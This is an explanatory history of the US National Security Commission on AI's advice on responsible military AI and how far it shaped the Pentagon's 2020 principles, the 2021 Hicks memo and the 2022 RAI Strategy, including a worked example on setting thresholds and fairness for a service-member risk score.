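# The National Security Commission on AI and the Pentagon's responsible AI policy

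## The commission and the Pentagon's five AI principles, 2018 to February 2020

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary 15-member body that advised the US President and Congress on AI and national security from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Some of its advice was about what the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) calls responsible AI, which means designing, testing, buying and using AI in ways that put the department's five ethical principles into practice. The commission published a list of recommended practices, the Key Considerations, in July 2020 and its final report in March 2021. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the department's own instructions on responsible AI in a memorandum (Department of Defense,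 2021).

The five principles came from another advisory group, the Defense Innovation Board, so the Pentagon was not simply following the commission's advice in this early period. The board also gave the Pentagon a list of steps for carrying out the principles. Schmidt chaired both the board and the commission.

### What Congress set up

Congress created the commission through section 1051 of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, which took effect in August 2018. Its task was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. Ethics was one of nine subjects Congress gave it to consider, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group that later sued the commission. Others included economic competitiveness, research funding, the workforce and the risks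 of military use. Congress thus started from the view that the United States needed more AI in defence, and treated ethics as a condition on how to get it.

The commission had no power to order anything. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed its powers in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), because they determined which claims he could hear. The statute required the commission to carry out a review and report its findings and recommendations. It could not make "final and binding" decisions, and he found no sign that it could issue subpoenas. It could ask for briefings, and received more than 100 in its first year. It could also draft laws and executive orders for others to adopt. Any change at the Pentagon needed a vote in Congress or an official's signature. The commission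 was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year.

The secretaries of defence and commerce and the leaders of six congressional committees chose the members. For instance, Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated William Mark of the research institute SRI, and the Republican congressman Greg Walden nominated Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, according to NSCAI's biographical list. According to NSCAI's longer biographies, Work spent 27 years on active duty in the Marine Corps, became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009, and was Deputy Secretary of Defense from May 2014 to July 2017. Hicks held the same office when she issued her memorandum.

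The membership was open to the objection that it gave industry too much weight and civil society no seat. Industry was the largest bloc and had the chair, but fell just short of a majority. By the jobs EPIC lists for December 2019, seven of the 15 members came from the technology business. Four held senior posts at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The other three were Schmidt, the venture investor Gilman Louie, and Christopher Darby of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the military and the intelligence agencies. Of the remaining members, five came from universities and research institutes, and three were former officials.

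The point about civil society is harder to answer. No member worked for a civil-liberties, human-rights or arms-control organisation. Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator who was then a fellow of the Open Society Foundation, came closest. An appendix to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch (for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) among the organisations the commission's staff had heard from, but talking to staff gave these groups a good deal less say than a vote on the text would have.

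### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commission held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public. EPIC asked for access to meetings and records, got neither, and sued in September 2019. According to Lawfare, EPIC argued that public access was especially important in national security, where outside oversight of AI is limited.

EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then used that ruling to argue that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee.

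On 1 June 2020 he rejected that argument as well. He noted that Congress had exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from both laws in the same act that created the AI commission, but had not exempted the AI commission. He ordered the AI commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public, and publish its records. The parties settled in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

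The commission replied in the preface to its *Final Report*, where it named transparency as one of its two guiding principles. By then it had streamed five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages under information requests, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. That is a respectable record, though government lawyers had spent months arguing that the commission did not have to open its meetings to the public. The dates matter for its ethics work because the commission prepared its interim report of November 2019 while its meetings were closed, and published the Key Considerations and the final report after the order.

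### The Defense Innovation Board gets there first

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of 16 technologists who advised the secretary of defence, had started earlier. The secretary asked it in 2018 to propose ethical principles for military AI, according to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. Its study took 15 months. According to the Board's *AI Principles*, the Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, whose participants ranged from retired four-star generals to arms control activists. It also received almost 200 pages of public comments. It tested the draft principles in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for ways a plan could fail.

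The Board voted for the principles in public on 31 October 2019, one week after the commission held a full meeting in private. Like the commission, the Board could only advise, and it left the decision to the Pentagon.

The Board issued the five principles with twelve recommendations for applying them, several of which bear directly on later Pentagon policy. It wanted the deputy secretary to set up a senior steering committee to keep AI projects consistent with the principles. It also wanted every service, command and agency to train its people in AI, from junior staff to senior leaders. It asked the Pentagon's testing office to adapt its procedures to AI and to create new ones where the old ones fell short. It asked the research office to develop benchmarks for reliability, including comparisons with human performance.

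The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's lead AI office, would sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk. Mature, low-risk uses could then move quickly while the rest got closer scrutiny. The JAIC would also assess whether the department was carrying the principles out properly.

Governance, testing and training are also central to the commission's later recommendations. Because the Board had proposed a steering body and a training requirement by October 2019, the presence of either in a later Pentagon policy is poor evidence, on its own, that the Pentagon was following the commission. The Board's twelve recommendations do not include standard documentation for datasets and models, or contract terms for buying AI, so the Board is a less likely source for later measures of that kind.

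Schmidt chaired the commission and the Defense Innovation Board at the same time. Doubleday (2019), in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*, reported his selection in January 2019 and described him as the Board's chairman. He left the Board in September 2020, according to Doubleday (2020), in *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board*. The Board's report, its vote and the Pentagon's adoption of the principles all fell within this overlap of about 20 months. This does not show that Schmidt wrote either body's advice, but the two were not independent, so agreement between them counts for less.

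### The interim report of November 2019

The commission published its interim report within weeks of the Board's vote. One of its seven "consensus principles" is that "ethics and strategic necessity are compatible with one another". NSCAI argued that responsible use of AI would keep public support, make operations more effective, preserve the integrity of the military profession and strengthen alliances. It also argued that failing to develop AI raises as many ethical problems as deploying it, and that there is an "ethical imperative" to speed up the fielding of systems that demonstrably protect Americans and could reduce civilian casualties.

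The argument depends on the word "demonstrably". Delay does harm people if tests can show that a system is safe and makes attacks more discriminating. But if nobody yet knows how to run such tests, the argument supports improving testing before speeding up fielding. And because the reasons all concern military and political benefit, they help least when a safeguard would lose time to a rival.

The commission acknowledged that people disagreed about AI in armed conflict and promised a clear view later. Its report never used the phrase "human in the loop" and mentioned the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in a footnote (Breaking Defense, 2019).

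Its chapter on ethics runs to two pages. The commission commended the Board for its principles and urged other agencies to do something similar. It called principles "an essential first step" and wrote that each organisation needs processes to enact them. It suggested that its own future recommendations might go further by identifying gaps in existing procedures, needed policy and technical standards, and areas for research and training.

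### Five principles and an office to coordinate them

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, announced that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to adopt the five principles, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The principles cover combat and non-combat uses. The final text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the Board's five headings but differs from the Board's draft in several places.

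| Principle | In plain words | Main changes from the Board's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Defence personnel use judgment and care, and answer for how they develop, deploy and use AI | Adds "care"; drops responsibility for "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias | "Avoid" bias becomes "minimize"; drops the reference to harm to persons |
| Traceable | The people concerned understand how a system works, and its methods, data sources and design records are open to audit | "Technical experts" becomes "relevant personnel" |
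| Reliable | Each system has stated uses, and testing for those uses continues throughout its life | "Robustness" becomes "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there is a way to switch them off if they misbehave | Drops the specific mention of "escalatory" behaviour |

The department replaced the Board's "should" with the firmer "will", but it loosened some of the content. It dropped the word "outcomes" from the Board's draft, although the commission had written three months earlier that everyone wanted humans to remain responsible for the outcomes of using AI. The department credited the Board for the principles, and its announcement quoted Schmidt as the Board's chair but did not mention the commission.

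The Department of Defense made the JAIC the "focal point for coordinating implementation", working through groups that gathered views from the services and from technical experts. This role was limited, and the announcement gave the JAIC no stated power to block projects that fell short of the principles. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, described the same office as the lead agency for applying AI for military purposes. He reported a budget request of $800 million for the JAIC and Project Maven, which used algorithms to look for possible targets in video.

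The press soon asked what the principles would change in practice. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called them hazy and said that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean many things.

"Reliable" is among the more concrete of the five principles, but it too leaves much open to interpretation. Suppose a company offers the Army software that picks out military vehicles in drone video. The principle requires a well-defined use and testing for that use across the system's life. An engineer still has to decide whether "finding vehicles in drone video" is specific enough or whether the definition must include terrain, weather and altitude. The engineer must also decide how many missed vehicles and wrongly flagged civilian lorries are acceptable, and whether a retrained model needs the full set of tests again. A contracting officer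 has to settle whether the company must hand over its test results and training data, who pays for retesting, and what failure rate justifies refusing delivery. Two careful teams could answer these questions differently and both reasonably claim to have followed the principle.

NSCAI also explained a technical difficulty in an appendix to its interim report. Deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most image recognition, work dependably only when conditions resemble their training data, and conditions in war change. Small alterations to an image can produce unexpected errors. Some systems keep learning after deployment, so the version in the field may differ from the one that passed testing. The commission concluded that traditional software verification was not sufficient for such systems, and that buying one was more like signing a maintenance contract than purchasing a product.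 It expected greater risk and slower fielding without "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence such as test results.

The Board had already asked for benchmarks and new test procedures, but the February 2020 announcement contained neither. The principles included no pass mark that an engineer or contracting officer could apply to the vehicle-spotting software.

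## What the commission recommended, March 2020 to March 2021

The commission started to fill in the missing detail within weeks of the Pentagon's announcement. It published recommendations each quarter rather than saving all its advice for the final report, because Congress and the agencies would settle the next year's budgets and laws before that report came out. Its advice on responsible AI began in March 2020 with training and record-keeping, and grew in July into the Key Considerations. In March 2021 the commission picked out a few priorities for senior leaders.

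### Training and records, March 2020

The first six recommendations on ethics are in Tab 6 of NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The commission aimed them at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the intelligence agencies and the FBI:

1. Teach ethical and responsible AI inside general AI courses.
2. Share that teaching with state, local, tribal and territorial police who work with DHS and the FBI.
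3. Set up an expert board to brief officials at least once a year on new ethical problems and good practice.
4. Agree on a single documentation strategy for all future datasets, models and systems.
5. Have each agency assess whether it has the resources to produce that documentation.
6. Have each agency assess whether its buyers can consult ethical, legal and technical experts, and whether its purchasing process makes them do so.

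The case for training was practical, because a purchasing official who understands bias is more likely to ask whether a product discriminates, and in 2020 officials had no fairness standard to rely on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation would convene the expert board, which would have to include people from civil society, a group largely missing from the commission itself.

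NSCAI's most detailed recommendations were about documentation. Developers would record what their data is, why and how they collected it, from whom, and which uses suit it. For a model, they would record its parameters and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how they trained and tested it, and the results. For a whole system, they would record how the datasets and models connect, what problems the connections might cause, and how the design deals with those problems.

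NIST would lead the work, and agencies would write the requirements into future purchases. The commission wanted Congress to order this within a year, and to pass a further mandate if an agency was slow to comply. The requirements would help the contracting officer buying the vehicle-spotting software, who could give every bidder the same list of records to supply. But the commission said the requirements should not infringe vendors' intellectual property, so a company could still refuse to hand over the training data itself.

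The Defense Innovation Board had not included standard documentation in its advice. The commission took its example from ABOUT ML, a documentation project of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes large technology companies. In July the commission also cited *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A Pentagon office could have taken the idea directly from either source.

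### The Key Considerations, July 2020

The commission's Key Considerations are recommended practices for developing and fielding AI responsibly. They cover five areas: values, engineering practices, system performance, human-AI interaction, and accountability and governance. The long version, in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, is for people who build and test systems. A shorter version, *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is for leaders and the public. The commission wanted the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and five other departments and agencies to adopt the practices for both the systems they build and those they buy.

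The values are privacy, fairness, inclusion, human rights and the law of armed conflict. To protect human rights, for instance, an agency might limit its use of observational data for new purposes. To comply with the law of armed conflict, it might give operators tools that help them tell active fighters from civilians and people who have surrendered.

Engineering choices that look purely technical also involve value judgments. For example, whoever sets the priorities for software that predicts aircraft faults has to balance missed faults against false alarms, and both against the number of sensors on the aircraft, and so must decide which matters most. The commission wanted developers to record such choices, experts to review them, and agencies to rule out certain outcomes where needed.

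The engineering practices start before anyone writes code, when a group with varied expertise asks who might suffer if the system fails and whether AI suits the job. Developers then keep the records described in March, plus error rates at each setting and the conditions that call for retesting. They build in logs so that investigators can work out what the system did. They also prepare for attacks, such as an enemy contaminating the training data or querying a model repeatedly to uncover its secret features. Red teams try to make the system fail, and because few people have the skills, the commission suggested that one team could serve many projects. These aims can conflict. For example, the commission warned that access points for auditors might also help an adversary learn how an algorithm works.

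The commission wanted performance tests that match real conditions and check for blind spots and unfairness. Testers should compare the system with the best current method, which may be a person. They should also measure how well people and machines perform together when they work as a team, and test chains of systems. In the commission's example, one program classifies objects on a track, a second ranks them as targets, and a third matches weapons to them. Each program can pass its own tests while the chain fails, and an upgrade to one can make the whole chain worse. Monitoring therefore has to continue in the field, with fresh tests for new settings and tasks.

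On human-AI interaction, the commission recommended that agencies decide what each operator does and assign the job to a specific person. It warned against relying on a "human in the loop" as a failsafe, because people get into the habit of confirming a computer's results without checking them. Its interim report had not used that phrase. The software should display a confidence level for its results and alert the operator when conditions differ from those it was trained for. Policies should cover handovers, since someone who unexpectedly receives control may freeze. Operators should learn how to read error rates, and retrain when a model changes.

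Accountability depends on the earlier records. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, a tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened. The commission accepted that this would make systems more expensive. It wanted agencies to name the people accountable for each part of a system and give staff a way to raise concerns, such as an ombudsman. It also wanted them to review the most sensitive systems thoroughly and hear grievances from people affected by a system. The commission acknowledged that no external body was specifically responsible for overseeing AI in national security, and left open how to change that.

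Agencies could have adopted some of these practices immediately, such as naming an accountable official. Others relied on methods that did not yet exist. The commission acknowledged that nobody had developed standards for AI audit trails and that testing combinations of AI systems needed more research. It also acknowledged that nobody had settled how to measure fairness and explainability, so an agency told to test for fairness would partly have to work out how to do it.

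Commission staff also drew up a table showing which practices put each of the Pentagon's five principles into effect. It first appeared in July, and again in October as an annex to NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), where the commission used it to show how the principles could build trust among NATO members. Every practice matches at least one principle, and every principle at least one practice. For example, logs and records serve "traceable". The table is good evidence that the commission shaped its advice to fit principles the Pentagon already had. It is much weaker evidence that the advice was enough, because a mark shows that a practice is relevant to a principle but not how much of the practice would satisfy it.

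### An example: flagging service members at risk

One of the commission's examples was software the JAIC was developing to identify service members close to becoming ineligible because of concerns about their readiness. Those it flagged could get early medical help or be referred into the disability process. The commission compared the software with a system from the health company Optum that recommended patients for extra care. Optum's system had assessed millions of Americans and put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage. The commission thought attention to bias from the start would have prevented this.

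As an example with invented numbers, suppose the software gives each of 10,000 service members a risk score from 0 to 100, and 500 of them will become ineligible without help.

| Score that triggers a flag | At-risk people found | At-risk people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 250 | 250 | 190 |
| 60 | 400 | 100 | 950 |
| 40 | 475 | 25 | 2,850 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 finds 150 more people and adds 760 false alarms, or about five for each extra person found. Lowering it again to 40 finds only 75 more people and adds 1,900 false alarms, or about 25 for each. So 60 is the best of these settings if a miss does between about 5 and 25 times as much harm as a false alarm.

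Engineers cannot get that ratio from the data, because it depends on what happens after a flag. If the only consequence is a medical check-up, a false alarm takes up an hour or so, and 40 may be the right choice. If a flag can contribute to ending someone's career, false alarms do far more harm and a higher threshold makes sense. The commission therefore called setting thresholds a value judgment. It wanted the agency to document the trade-off, its reasons, and the rates of false alarms and misses it would accept. The agency would also record where the medical data came from and any restrictions on reusing it.

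The overall figures can hide unfairness. At a threshold of 60, the software finds 80% of the 500 people at risk. But suppose 400 of them are men and 100 are women, and it finds 340 of the men and 60 of the women. It then misses 15% of the men and 40% of the women. The agency could lower the threshold for women, but that would probably give healthy women more false alarms than healthy men. The commission noted that two definitions of fairness sometimes cannot both be satisfied. The agency therefore has to choose one, explain why, and test against it. It should also test whether doctors who use the software do better than doctors who don't.

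Once the software is in use, the agency should monitor its error rates and retest it before using it on a new group, such as applying a model trained on soldiers to sailors. Error rates are hard to measure here because a flag that leads to successful treatment looks like a false alarm when the person stays eligible. The commission cited a related problem, in which a system changes the behaviour it is learning from.

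The commission wanted appeals to cover an AI system's inferences and recommendations as well as its decisions, so that a service member could contest a risk score even if a medical board made the final decision. It did not specify who would hear the appeal, how quickly, or whether the contested result would stand in the meantime.

### Justified confidence and the final report

Chapter 7 of the March 2021 final report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, returned to these subjects. The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international engineering standard for systems and software. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. A doctor who treats the risk score as a reminder needs less evidence than a board that relies on it to end careers.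 The commission left the people in charge of each system to decide how much confidence is enough.

An Army research board used the phrase as the title of a workshop in September 2022, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). But any defence engineer could have found the phrase in the standard, so its use in a later Pentagon document would not prove that it came from the commission.

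The five issue areas in Chapter 7 are reliability, human-AI teaming, testing, leadership, and accountability. On reliability, NSCAI asked for more research funding and for systems that check their own data and limit the damage when a component fails. On teaming, it proposed a long-running programme at national security laboratories, because people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others.

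The Pentagon uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The commission concluded that AI needed "an entirely new type of TEVV". It wanted the Pentagon to test continuously, make testing tools easier to obtain throughout the department, and rework how it sets requirements for new systems. It also wanted new or updated test ranges: live ranges with real people and equipment, virtual ones where real people use simulators, and constructive ones that simulate both. It had already proposed a testing framework and test beds for commercial AI in July 2020, in its chapter on defence research.

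The commission's most concrete new proposal was to put a full-time, senior responsible AI lead in every department or agency critical to national security, and in each branch of the armed services. Each lead would promote training, give expert advice, coordinate with other agencies and shape purchasing policy. At the time, only the Pentagon had a dedicated official in charge of responsible AI, while people in other national security agencies typically did the work part time and as volunteers. Unlike most of the commission's advice, this proposal is specific enough that anyone can check whether a service has followed it.

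On accountability, the commission repeated its July advice on audits, channels for raising concerns, reviews of high-risk systems and appeals. It also wanted agencies to extend their policies to the whole life of an AI system. It noted that vendors wanted clearer rules on what monitoring equipment and audit features to build in.

The chapters of the final report contain only the main recommendations. NSCAI put the steps for agencies in separate "Blueprints for Action", including one for chapter 7. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* also lists the abridged Key Considerations, so the practices from July 2020 remained part of the commission's final advice.

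### Safeguards without binding limits

A fair criticism of this advice is that it proposed safeguards but no binding limits. Chapter 7's recommendations do not name any use of AI that agencies must give up, or any error rate that would keep a system out of service. They also do not give the new responsible AI leads the power to stop a project. In July 2020 the commission had called its practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling", but it also let agencies weigh the cost of each practice and decide how far to follow it, so the practices were not really a minimum standard.

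The commission defended this flexibility by arguing that risks depend on how a system is used. For example, testing how several AI systems interact is pointless for a system that works alone, and for some systems, making the output interpretable is a better goal than explaining it fully. The commission also reasoned that agencies know their own missions and that good practice was changing quickly. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) argued that waiting to adopt AI would leave service members more vulnerable, but warned that hurrying would be dangerous if it lost the public's confidence.

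These are good reasons to let agencies choose their tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether a limit applies. A medical tool and a weapon need different maximum error rates, but Congress could require each agency to set one before it fields a system and to withdraw the system if it exceeds the limit. The commission had suggested a similar legal backstop for documentation in March 2020, but it did not attach one to the Key Considerations in July. An agency could therefore accept a 40% miss rate for women in the disability software, write down its reasons, and still claim to have followed the commission's advice.

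## What entered law and Pentagon policy, January 2021 to June 2022

Congress wrote one of the commission's ethics recommendations into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, which took effect on 1 January 2021. The Pentagon issued its own policy in the Hicks memo of May 2021 and the Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy of June 2022. Successive drafts show how the commission's text became law. Its effect on the memo and the strategy is harder to establish, because the Pentagon also had other advice and work of its own under way.

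### One ethics recommendation becomes law

In March 2020 the commission's staff drafted bill text to go with its recommendations and left the final wording to Congress. On buying AI, NSCAI proposed that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence each assess their own purchasing within 180 days. They would answer four questions:

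1. Do we have enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to buy responsibly developed AI?
2. Can we bring in outsiders where we lack it?
3. Does our purchasing process encourage or require buyers to consult these experts?
4. How can we measure the experts' involvement?

Two members of the House Armed Services Committee, Democrat James Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, took up the drafts that summer and each offered a package of amendments. The committee listed both packages as recommendations from the commission (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). Stefanik's included the purchasing assessment as section 253. The assessment was section 248 in the committee's version of the bill, according to the contents list on the legislation website Bill Sponsor, and section 235 in the final act.

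All four questions are in the act, in the same order and often in the same words. For example, the commission's "quantitative and qualitative metrics" became "quantitative and qualitative standards". The act also kept the 180-day deadline. Section 235, in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), is strong evidence of the commission's influence because its history is documented and its wording closely resembles the commission's.

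Stefanik's amendment narrowed the duty from four agencies to the Pentagon alone, and the final act required a briefing to Congress instead of the written report she had proposed. Congress added a question about how the Pentagon could best apply ethical AI standards "in acquisition processes and supply chains". It also told the Pentagon to explain its procedures for keeping its AI work consistent with those standards.

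Section 235 requires only an assessment and a briefing. If the Pentagon found that its buyers had no access to ethicists, it could comply by telling Congress so and describing any remedy it had tried or needed. Meanwhile, a contracting officer could still buy the vehicle-spotting software without consulting an ethicist.

Neither package includes the other five ethics recommendations of March 2020. Langevin's included AI training for recruiters and other personnel staff, but the listed subjects, which run from software development to cybersecurity, leave out ethics. The most important omission is a clause the commission had drafted that gave a working group under NIST 180 days to produce a documentation strategy for the national security agencies. The Armed Services Committee may have passed over this duty because it was spread across several departments and the committee legislates mainly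 for the Pentagon, but that doesn't explain why it left out ethics training for the Pentagon's own staff.

Three other sections of the act bear on who would oversee military AI:

- Section 232 had the director of the JAIC, the Pentagon's lead AI office, report directly to the deputy secretary of defence for two years. The commission had wanted a direct line to the secretary.
- Section 233 created a board of outside experts to advise the JAIC, including on ethics. The commission's expert board would have sat under NIST and briefed several agencies, so the resemblance is loose.
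- Section 236 allowed the secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. The commission had proposed such a committee and Langevin's amendment would have required it, but the act made it optional and ended the authority in October 2024. Its job was to keep the military technologically ahead, and its listed duties do not mention ethics.

The Key Considerations came too late for this bill. The commission submitted them with its other second-quarter recommendations on 22 July 2020, one day after the House passed its version and one day before the Senate did. A Democratic committee staffer told the trade publication Defense Daily that another proposal from the same batch had missed the bill because it came too late. Langevin and Stefanik hoped to put more of the commission's final recommendations into the fiscal 2022 act, according to the news site MeriTalk, but this doesn't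 show that any particular clause of that act came from the commission.

### The Hicks memo of May 2021

Hicks signed her memo on 26 May 2021, less than three months after the commission's final report. She reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to all the department's AI, "of any scale", in combat and in office work. She then set out six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out, according to the Department of Defense:

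1. RAI governance: oversight and accountability, both across the department and within each part of it, with incentives to adopt responsible AI.
2. Warfighter trust: training for the people who use AI, and a testing framework that includes monitoring in use.
3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase and use.
4. Requirements validation: responsible AI as part of the official statements of what a new system must do.
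5. Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities, other agencies and allies.
6. AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand responsible AI.

The JAIC would coordinate the work through a new RAI Working Council, with members from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 other offices, including the general counsel, the inspector general, the chief weapons tester and the privacy staff. This put lawyers, testers and buyers in the same group. But Hicks set the members' rank at colonel, Navy captain or the civilian equivalent. People at that level can draft policy and pass on objections but cannot settle a dispute between two under secretaries. The Defense Innovation Board had asked for a senior steering committee.

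Hicks gave the council four tasks. The dates below count forward from the day she signed.

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form the council and train its members | Offices name members by 9 June 2021; the JAIC trains them within 30 days of that |
| Write the RAI Strategy | First version by 24 August 2021; final version by 23 October 2021 |
| Plan how to build a group of RAI experts and a workforce that knows the basics | Presentation by 1 October 2021 |
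| Recommend how to include responsible AI when buying AI | Report by 23 September 2021 |

The deadlines made the memo more concrete than the February 2020 announcement of the principles. But all four tasks produce plans, reports or trained staff. None changes what a programme office has to do before it fields a system, which Hicks left to the strategy.

### From tenets to lines of effort

The final strategy came out on 22 June 2022, eight months late. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) called the 47-page document "long-awaited". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had by then taken over from the JAIC, announced the strategy in *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022).

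The strategy keeps Hicks's six tenets and divides the work under them into numbered tasks called lines of effort. The first digit indicates the tenet, so line 1.1.2 belongs to governance and line 3.1.1 to products and acquisition. Each line has a named office in charge, so a member of Congress can find out whom to ask about its progress.

How much a line of effort requires depends on its verb. An office told to develop a testing tool has to produce one, but an office told to "explore whether" a review process is needed can finish by deciding that it isn't. The table compares the commission's main recommendations with both documents.

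| The commission's recommendation | Hicks memo, May 2021 | RAI Strategy, June 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testing framework with continuous testing, shared tools, and new or updated test ranges | A framework with real-time monitoring, confidence measures and user feedback | Lines 2.1.1 to 2.1.3 cover a framework, tools and ranges | Close |
| Rework the process that sets requirements for AI systems | Tenet 4 adds responsible AI to requirements | Tenet 4 again | Partial: adds to the process instead of restructuring it |
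| A full-time, senior RAI lead in each service | Council members only | Line 1.1.2: "designate or hire" RAI leads | Partial: leads need not be full-time or senior |
| One documentation standard for data, models and systems, shared by the national security agencies | Restates the "traceable" principle | Lines 3.2.1 and 3.2.3 cover documentation | Partial: applies to one department |
| Documentation and monitoring requirements in purchases | A report on buying AI | Line 3.1.1 covers contract terms | Close |
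| Training in responsible AI | Tenet 6, and training for the council | Line 6.2 | Close |
| A way for people to raise concerns | No specific measure | Line 1.1.6 | Close |
| A review of the most sensitive or high-risk systems | No specific measure | Line 1.4.1: "explore whether" to have one | Weak |
| Appeals for people affected by an AI system | No specific measure | No clear counterpart | None |

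Testing is the closest match because the strategy covers all three parts of the commission's proposal. On requirements, Hicks named the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of senior officers that approves what new joint systems must do. If the council required a maximum error rate for the vehicle-spotting software, a supplier would have to meet it. Neither the memo nor the commission's advice sets such a rate.

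The phrase "designate or hire" weakens the commission's most easily verified proposal, because a service could comply by giving the title to an officer who already has a full-time job. The commission had warned against a very similar arrangement because it doubted that agencies could fully adopt its practices without full-time staff. In the strategy's favour, naming an existing officer takes days, while creating a senior post can take much longer, and a part-time lead may do more good than a vacancy.

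The clearest gap is the lack of an appeals process. The commission asked for one along with a reporting channel, but the Pentagon took up only the channel. If the readiness software wrongly flagged a sailor as likely to become ineligible for service, someone could report the fault through the channel in line 1.1.6, and the Pentagon might correct the model. But the sailor would also need an official to reconsider the score before a board relied on it.

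### How much came from the commission

Hicks's memo does not mention the commission, but this is weak evidence that the commission didn't influence it. The memo doesn't mention the Defense Innovation Board either, even though the Board drafted the five principles that Hicks reprinted in full.

The commission had access to the people involved. Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners presented the final recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021 (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, *Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). On 9 April, Work held a news conference at the Pentagon with Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the director of the JAIC (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Hicks signed the memo less than seven weeks later and put Groen's office in charge of carrying it out. The JAIC's staff very likely knew the commission's recommendations by then,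 but they may not have worked from them.

One passage of the memo does resemble the final report. NSCAI had recommended "establishing a TEVV framework and culture that integrates continuous testing" (TEVV is the Pentagon's term for testing and related checks). Hicks also asked for a framework for these checks "that integrates real-time monitoring". The wording may well be borrowed, but these words are common in defence policy, and the Board had asked for new AI test procedures in 2019.

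The strategy contains firmer evidence. Its glossary credits the commission's final report for the definitions of explainability, machine learning and TEVV, so someone working on the strategy had the report. The reference list omits it, but given the glossary, the omission doesn't show that the drafters ignored it. The machine learning definition has little bearing on policy, but the TEVV definition matters somewhat more because lines 2.1.1 to 2.1.3 are about testing. The strategy also uses the phrase "justified confidence". The drafters could have found it in the international engineering standard, but given the credited definitions, they more likely got it from the commission.

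However, the JAIC had begun its own work on responsible AI before the final report came out, and the Pentagon already had its dedicated lead in place. In June 2021 the JAIC's chief of responsible AI, Alka Patel, and its chief of test and evaluation, Jane Pinelis, appeared with Groen at another news conference, according to DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021). Hicks based the council's training on an existing JAIC pilot called Responsible AI Champions. So the JAIC could have produced much of the material on testing and training without the commission.

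Public statements by Patel and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin don't settle how much the commission influenced Pentagon policy, because neither official credited it with a particular tenet or task. Patel said in January 2021 that the new defence act "can inform and support our efforts" to put the principles into practice, and she pointed to sections 233 and 235, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). Her remark supports an indirect influence, since section 235 came from the commission's draft, but it also shows that her office had already started the work. Austin told the commission's own conference in July 2021 that the Pentagon's AI "must reinforce our democratic values, protect our rights, ensure our safety", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To Responsible AI* (2021). He was speaking about values,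 and Hicks had signed her memo weeks before.

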